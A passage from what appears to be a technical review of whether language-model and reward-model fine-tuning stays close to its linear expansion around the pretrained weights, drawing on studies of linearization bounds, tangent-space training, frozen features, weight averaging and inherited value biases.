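A developer can also try to enforce laziness by penalising distance from the pretrained weights, as the bandit loss does. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to a squared-error loss and derive bounds for gradient descent with very small steps. Let G be the largest gradient of the outputs near θ₀, C the fastest rate at which that gradient changes, and E₀ the size of the starting error. Their second theorem bounds the distance after training for time t:

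‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2GE₀(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Without a penalty, the bound grows in proportion to time. With one, it levels off at 2GE₀/λ. The third theorem bounds the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of a linearized model trained separately from the same start:

output gap ≤ 2G²E₀(4CE₀/λ + 1)·(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

Both theorems assume that G and C hold in a ball of radius r around θ₀. The fourth theorem shows that a penalty of at least 2GE₀/r keeps the weights inside that ball permanently. With a weaker penalty, the bound on the output gap holds only for a limited time.

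Because of the "+1", the bound on the output gap keeps growing with training time even though the bound on the distance levels off. If the network is exactly linear, C is zero, but the bound still grows. In the proof, the penalty applies to the network but not to the linearized model, so their outputs can diverge even without curvature. The theorem therefore does not isolate the linearization error.

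The bound also quickly stops being informative. The proofs assume that training error never increases in either run, which already limits the distance between their outputs to 2E₀. The bound exceeds 2E₀ once t passes 1/λ + 1/G², where 1/G² is about one gradient step at the largest stable step size.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base with Adam and a cross-entropy loss. They applied the penalty only when moving back towards the pretrained weights would not raise the loss. The table shows some of their results for film reviews (SST-2) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA).

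| λ | SST-2 distance | SST-2 output gap | SST-2 accuracy | CoLA distance | CoLA output gap | CoLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 |

A stronger penalty always shortened the distance but did not always reduce the output gap. On film reviews, the gap was larger at λ = 0.1 than with no penalty, although the weights had moved much less. The gap was smallest on both tasks at λ = 50, but accuracy was lower than with no penalty, by 2.3 points on film reviews and 5.1 points on grammar. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that values up to 10 bring the two models closer without losing much accuracy.

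On film reviews, raising λ from 0.1 to 50 made the distance 5.4 times smaller but only halved the output gap. In a smooth network, the linearization error at fixed weights would typically shrink by the square of that 5.4, or about 30 times. Much of the gap probably comes from the two training runs ending at different weights, an effect these measurements do not separate from nonlinearity.

The models still disagreed substantially under the heaviest penalty (λ = 50). The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions on film reviews was 0.32, compared with 0.54 with no penalty. If these are averages per review in natural-log units, 0.32 is about the divergence between predictions of 88 per cent and 50 per cent.

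This experiment linearizes the model in the adapter's two thin matrices, so the results are evidence against lazy training of those matrices, but not of the full weight matrix.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the condition number of the kernel at the starting weights to predict which tasks will be hard. This is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. With adapters on the key matrices of three layers, the condition number was 2,320 for grammar, 451 for SST-2, 39 for Yelp reviews and 10 for IMDb film reviews. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 73 per cent on grammar to 89 per cent on IMDb. This is weak evidence for the theory, because there are only four datasets and the starting kernel could predict difficulty even if the kernel changed a lot during training.

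### Training the linear expansion itself

A model may train nonlinearly even when a linear model would have performed just as well. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) distinguished whether fine-tuning was linear from whether a linear model could perform as well. They used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, and fine-tuned three sizes of its image network on eight classification tasks, including classifying car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs.

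"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" first put the fine-tuned CLIP weights into the model's first-order expansion, as Malladi and colleagues had done. Accuracy on individual tasks fell significantly for all three model sizes, so CLIP had not trained lazily. The paper then fine-tuned in tangent space, which means training the expansion itself, starting from the same pretrained weights. In most cases, accuracy was very similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The tangent features were therefore good enough for these tasks, even though ordinary fine-tuning had not relied on them alone.

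The difference also shows when the weight updates from all eight tasks are added to one model. The next table gives the combined model's average accuracy.

| CLIP image network | Pretrained | Ordinary updates | Ordinary updates in the expansion | Updates trained in the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 76.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 81.3 |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 88.5 |

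The expansion recovered 38, 48 and 52 per cent of the improvement from ordinary updates, from the smallest network to the largest. Only the largest would pass the threshold of Malladi and colleagues. This could mean that larger models train more lazily, but adding eight updates together is not the same as training on one task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tuned the size of the combined update separately for the network and the expansion.

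Updates trained in tangent space worked better when combined than ordinary ones because they interfered less with each other. This is one reason later research has kept using the method. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty to linearized fine-tuning to reduce the interference further, and *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) uses linearized fine-tuning to measure how similar two language tasks are. Both papers impose linearity, so their results do not show that ordinary fine-tuning is linear.

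Pretraining seems to make the tangent features useful. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started the smallest network from random weights, ordinary training averaged 48.5 per cent on single tasks and tangent-space training only 27.8 per cent. This gap resembles the large losses that Chizat and colleagues saw with randomly initialised image classifiers. For the largest network, tangent-space training did better than ordinary training, at 24.8 per cent against 18.0 per cent, but both scores are poor.

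A developer could train a reward model in tangent space too. Each step would take a constant factor more compute than ordinary training, because software can compute the expansion without storing a separate gradient for every input. The linearization error would be zero, so the width conditions that control it would be unnecessary. The developer would still need the penalty and a fully converged fit, and the error margins could still be too wide to be useful, as they were in the infinite-width example. The evidence for CLIP comes from image classification, so it is still unknown whether such a model would predict preferences as well as an ordinary one.

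### Running the test on a large reward model

Most of these language experiments used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. Reward models often have 7 billion or more, so the RoBERTa results may not carry over to them, whether they support lazy training or not. A larger model may start closer to what people prefer, which would favour lazy training. But reward models train on far more data, and on several of RoBERTa's tasks the kernel's disadvantage grew with the amount of data.

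The linearization test is feasible at this scale. For each response, it needs the reward at the starting weights, the reward at the trained weights, and the derivative of the reward along the straight line between them. Standard software computes that derivative in one pass, using a small multiple of the compute needed to score the response. If training raised a score gap from 0.1 to 1.3 and the linear expansion gave 0.9, the error would be 0.4, a third of the learned change. Averaging this ratio over held-out comparisons would measure linearization error in the same units as the bandit theorem.

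Measuring how far the kernel drifts takes more storage. The gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so the gradients for 1,000 responses would need 16 terabytes for each of the two sets of weights. Random projections, like those in a low-rank adapter, could compress the gradients with little effect on the kernel.

Public weights are often not enough for either test because they don't include the output layer's initial values. If those values were random, a tester would have to recover them from the training code and random seed. If they were zero, the linearization test only measures how much the scores change when the original transformer replaces the fine-tuned one and the trained output layer stays the same.

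## Frozen features, weight averaging and inherited preferences in reward models

Nobody seems to have published a linearization test on a large language reward model. Other experiments give less direct evidence. They show how much reward models gain from fine-tuning the language model, what happens when researchers average their weights, and how far they keep the preferences of the model they started from.

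### Frozen language models against trained ones

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained two kinds of reward model from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. One kept the language model frozen and trained a small nonlinear network on its final representation. The other used the usual linear output layer and fine-tuned the language model with rank-32 adapters. Both were trained on subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each ranked correctly. The last two columns are for tests with different kinds of prompts and responses.

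| Training pairs | Language model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

On Unified-Feedback, fifty times as much data raised accuracy by 1.6 points for the frozen version and 6.0 points for the trained version. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen version led by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, which is out of distribution. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a random output layer distorts the pretrained features when data are scarce, but HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so the lead could be chance.

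The closest comparison for full fine-tuning comes from a model that scores text about images. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of preferences from AI judges. A linear layer on the frozen model ranked 55.1 per cent of held-out RLAIF-V pairs correctly, compared with 63.7 per cent for full fine-tuning, which left only the image encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning also scored higher on two separate benchmarks, with 61.3 against 54.4 on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench and 72.7 against 67.2 on VL-RewardBench without the items that overlap the training data. These are single runs, and the frozen version processed about twice as many pairs during training.

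The size of the gap also depends on which layer's features the output layer uses. Reward models usually use the final hidden state, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Li and colleagues found better features in lower layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the linear layer from the top of the network to six layers below it raised accuracy on the same five categories from 57.5 to 63.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues' frozen models use the final hidden state, so their results probably understate what frozen features can do.

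The training data matter too. When Li and colleagues trained the frozen 2-billion-parameter model to prefer real image captions over copies with one altered detail, it scored 74.7 per cent on the non-overlapping part of VL-RewardBench, slightly above the fully fine-tuned model trained on RLAIF-V. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) put reward layers on frozen Qwen 1.5 models and found that the layers learned more slowly than when the language model was trained too. The layers beat the language model's own probabilities on the GLUE tasks but not on reading comprehension.

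### Why a frozen model is stricter than a lazy one

When the language model is frozen, a reward model can use only the output layer's part of the tangent kernel, which compares the final representations of two responses. A lazily trained reward model can also use the gradients with respect to all the weights below that layer. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the linear output layer has 2,048 weights, while full fine-tuning has about a million times as many tangent features.

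Suppose the representation of a response is x₁ + w·x₂, where w starts at 0, and the output layer multiplies it by 1. Responses with (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0) and (1, 1) both start with a representation of 1, so any output layer on the frozen model gives them the same score. The gradients of their scores with respect to w are 0 and 1, so raising w to 0.5 gives scores of 1 and 1.5. The first-order expansion predicts both scores exactly, which means training w is perfectly lazy even though it separates two responses that the frozen model cannot.

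Lazy training and feature change could therefore each explain the gap between frozen and trained models. Either could also explain why the gap grows with more data, since a model with few usable features stops improving sooner. Training a third model in tangent space, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did with CLIP, could separate the two explanations. If that model matched the ordinary reward model, the gap would come from the extra tangent features rather than from changes in them.

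Yang and colleagues' frozen reward model is close to the embedding-based one that Verma and colleagues describe, which fits the bandit theorem's assumptions best. With 400,000 pairs, the frozen model was 8.3 points less accurate than one whose language model was also trained. With a linear output layer, the linearization error would be zero, and Li and colleagues point out that a fixed quadratic penalty gives the fit a unique minimum. A developer could therefore meet several of the theorem's conditions by freezing the language model, but would probably lose some accuracy.

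A second experiment by Yang and colleagues is evidence against lazy training. They kept the language model's original output layer alongside the reward layer and added a small text-generation loss, which preserves the hidden states' ability to produce text. This raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 65.1 to 71.9 per cent with 8,000 pairs, and from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent with 400,000 pairs. If ordinary training had barely changed the hidden states, a loss that preserves them should have had little effect.

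This evidence is moderate because the added loss also trains the model to write the preferred responses, which could itself help. The improved models also had a nonlinear reward layer by default. With 400,000 pairs, a variant with a linear layer still scored 71.5 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model, so the nonlinear layer does not explain all of the improvement.

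### What weight averaging can test

Suppose two reward models start from the same weights, θ₀, and training takes them to θ₁ and θ₂. If the reward is exactly linear in the weights, then for every response x

f(x; (θ₁ + θ₂)/2) = ½·f(x; θ₁) + ½·f(x; θ₂)

When the reward is linear in the weights, averaging two models' weights gives the same result as averaging their rewards. In a smooth nonlinear network, the two results differ by about one eighth of the squared distance between the models' weights times the curvature of the reward along the line between them.

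The averaging test covers only the region between the two trained models, which may be far from the starting weights. In the earlier reward model, the score is sin(xS), where S is the sum of the weights and starts at zero. If two runs end at S = 2.9 and S = 3.1, their rewards for x = 1 are 0.239 and 0.042, which average 0.140. Averaging the weights gives S = 3 and nearly the same reward, 0.141, although the expansion around the starting weights gives a reward of 3. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for lazy training, though failing it is good evidence against it.

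Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *WARM* (2024), while looking for a more efficient alternative to ensembles of reward models. They trained copies of PaLM-XXS, a small language model, to rank summaries of Reddit posts, using labels from a larger language model. Each run took 10,000 steps with batches of 128. They started every run with the same output layer, which they had set by linear probing.

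They tested four pairs of models on 92,000 comparisons of summaries written by other language models:

- two stages of a single run, after 8,000 and 10,000 steps
- two runs that saw the data in different orders
- two runs with different learning rates, 10^−4 and 4 × 10^−5
- two runs that began from different stages of the preceding supervised training

In all four cases, the accuracy of the averaged weights closely followed that of the averaged rewards and was often slightly higher. Every result lay between about 75.8 and 76.5 per cent.

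This favours near-linearity between the trained models, but accuracy is not a sensitive measure of curvature. If two models already rank most pairs the same way, nearly any reasonable way of combining them will preserve those rankings, even if the sizes of the reward gaps differ.

Ramé and colleagues justify the similarity with a Taylor expansion valid when the distance between the two models is far below 1. Their models were probably further apart than that. If their optimiser, Adafactor, takes steps about as large as Adam's, the random-walk estimate for 10,000 steps at their lowest learning rate of 10^−5 gives a change of 0.001 per weight. Two independent runs of a network with only a million weights would then be about 1.4 apart. Low curvature between the models is a better explanation than a small distance.

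They also note that weight averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, even when the networks start from the same random weights. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than the random initialization that the bandit proofs depend on.

### Where averaged weights and averaged rewards differ

When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, averaging the weights reproduced far fewer of the swapped labels than averaging the rewards did, and slightly fewer of the correct ones. Weight averaging was also more accurate on new summaries. For one pair of models, the difference was at most about four points on the swapped labels and less than one point on the new summaries. An exactly linear model would have shown no difference on any of these sets, so these models were not exactly linear.

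Their explanation relies on features that differ between runs. In their simplified model, a feature affects the reward only if the network extracts it and the output layer uses it. Suppose one run in five learns a feature. Averaging the rewards of many runs multiplies that feature's contribution by 0.2. Averaging the weights multiplies both the extraction step and the output layer's use of the feature by 0.2, so its contribution is multiplied by 0.04. A feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution under both methods. Averaging weights therefore suppresses the accidental features that a single run uses to memorise wrong labels.

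A lazy network would not show this effect, because its features would be the same in every run. If the explanation is right, the main advantage of weight averaging over ensembles comes from a departure from lazy training. But the models may have departed from it in only a small part of what they learned, since the two methods agreed so closely when the labels were clean.

The methods also differed when Ramé and colleagues trained language models against the rewards. Averaging the weights of two reward models led to clearly higher scores from an independent, larger reward model than averaging their rewards did. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with unusually high rewards, so it can magnify small differences between two reward functions and lead to responses unlike any in the test set. A reward model may be close to linear on ordinary summaries but much less so on these responses.

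### Later work on merging

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) merged reward models trained with different random seeds. Merging improved ordinary reward models marginally. For models that predict a distribution of rewards, merging helped more if they were trained with a regression loss, but did harm if they were trained by maximum likelihood. These results fit both accounts. A worse merged model counts against linearity only if averaging the original models' outputs would have worked better.

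*Merge and Guide* (2025) tested value models, which steer a language model as it writes a response. For balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, merging the value models' weights gave nearly the same results as combining their predictions. This mildly favours linearity, but the comparison used the average quality of the finished text rather than the predicted values, and value models differ from ordinary reward models.

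The clearest nonlinearity appears in *DogeRM* (2024), which mixes a reward model's weights with those of a language model specialised in mathematics or programming. As the mathematics model's share rose from 0 to 1, the reward gap between good and bad mathematics answers grew and then shrank. If the reward were linear in the weights along the line between these two models, the gap would have changed at a constant rate. But the mathematics model had extensive training of its own, and reward-model training may not move the weights as far or in the same direction.

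A stricter averaging test would compare rewards rather than accuracies. For each response, a researcher would subtract the average of the two models' rewards from the weight-averaged model's reward, then divide by the typical reward difference between responses to the same prompt. Unlike the linearization test, this doesn't require the initial output layer, but the two models must start from the same initialization.

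### Preferences inherited from the language model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "freedom" and "success", or with communion, such as "love" and "family".

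The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The word probabilities of Gemma and Llama themselves showed the same leanings before and after instruction tuning.

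The ten models differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The two models in each pair had the same data and settings, with rank-32 adapters and two passes over the data. On the 77,000 comparisons of the Skywork dataset, the gap between the models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed over the next few thousand steps, then stabilised about a third of the way through training but did not close.

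More data made the final gap smaller. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the difference between Gemma and Llama largely disappeared only at roughly 100,000. Reward models built on Qwen, which lean towards communion even more than Gemma does, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

Lazy training predicts this kind of inheritance. The tangent features come entirely from the starting weights, so two language models will generalise differently from the same comparisons, especially to questions those comparisons rarely cover. A reward model discards the language model's output layer, so the inherited preferences must come from the layers below it and cannot simply be left over from the initial scores.

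But a network whose features change would also inherit preferences, because training on comparisons changes little that they don't cover. The gap could also narrow under lazy training, because two lazy models with different tangent features can converge on the same rewards once there is enough data to determine them. The inheritance results therefore fit both accounts. A kernel classifier fitted at the starting weights to the same comparisons could help decide between them. If it reproduced the gap at each amount of data, that would favour lazy training.

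There is also slight evidence the other way. Christian and colleagues included Gemma and Llama reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with the text-generation loss, and found a striking gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons. They suggest preserving the hidden states may also preserve the inherited preferences, but say this needs more targeted experiments. If they are right, ordinary training probably removes those preferences partly by changing the hidden states.

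### An exploratory look at the features

A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's internal values into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies this method to a preference model (another name for a reward model) built on GPT-J, which has roughly 7 billion parameters. It describes 32,000 features in each of six layers and tests which of them affect the reward.

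Many of the influential features were superficial. One responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the reward for web addresses or raised it for exchanges of thanks. In removal tests, the features usually accounted for only part of a reward difference. The analysis covered only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest reward gaps, out of about 155,000.

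The post proposes that a preference model mostly reuses features from pretraining, which would be consistent with lazy training, but labels this "an unsubstantiated hypothesis". Testing it would require the same analysis of GPT-J before preference training. The penalty on web addresses matches the preference data, in which a reader counted 940 training pairs with "https://" only in the rejected response and 199 with it only in the preferred one. Preference training could have produced this penalty by attaching a negative weight to an existing feature or by building a new one, so the results are consistent with both lazy training and feature learning.

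Even if the features before and after training matched completely, this would not show that training was lazy, because the autoencoder describes a layer's values, not its gradients.

### How the loss drives reward gaps apart

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the rewards apart even after the model ranks a pair correctly. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write its gradient for a pair with reward gap d as

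(σ(d) − 1)·∇(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The first factor is −0.5 at a gap of 0, −0.12 at a gap of 2 and −0.007 at a gap of 5. It never reaches zero, so a gradient descent step always widens the gap a little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, which has no finite solution when some choice of coefficients ranks every pair correctly.

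The growth is slow in a lazy model trained by plain gradient descent. For a single pair whose gap starts at zero, small steps give

d + e^d = 1 + kt

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate, and k is the squared length of the difference between the two responses' tangent features. The gap is about 2.2 at kt = 10, 4.6 at kt = 100 and 6.9 at kt = 1,000, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. Adam can widen the gap faster because rescaling its steps largely cancels the shrinking factor.

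Growing reward gaps therefore fit both accounts, since they appear even in an exactly linear model. But in a real network they make it harder for training to stay lazy, because the weights have to keep moving to widen the gaps, and any curvature matters more the further the weights move.

The experiment by Ramé and colleagues with swapped labels shows how far a reward model can memorise noisy preferences. Their runs made about ten passes over the data, assuming each Reddit post supplied one comparison. The models ranked about 77 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, so without memorisation they would have reproduced only about 23 per cent of the swapped labels. One pair of models reproduced between 45 and 49 per cent.

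Training for a single pass limits both memorisation and the growth of the gaps. Each step uses a pair the model has not seen before, so training cannot keep widening the gap on the same pair. If the gaps become too wide in general, the model will be confidently wrong on some of the new pairs, and those pairs produce the largest gradients, which narrow the gaps again. For pairs on which people agree with the model 70 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and at 88 per cent agreement it is lowest at about 2.

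Yang and colleagues trained adapters for two passes but limited full fine-tuning to one because they found it more prone to overfitting. A single pass keeps the required change in output modest, which makes lazy training more plausible under the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. It doesn't show that training is lazy, because the network's output may be strongly nonlinear in its weights even over a gap of 1 or 2.

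Xie and colleagues also report a possible sign of changing features. They found that, among pairs with similar reward gaps, the gradient is larger when the two responses' final representations are farther apart, so they divide each pair's contribution to the loss by that distance. Because the scale of the representations can drift during training, they also track the average distance and correct for it. A lazy model would also show the link between gradient and distance, but its representations would drift only slightly. A large drift would contradict fixed features, because the final representation is the part of the tangent features that comes from the output layer.
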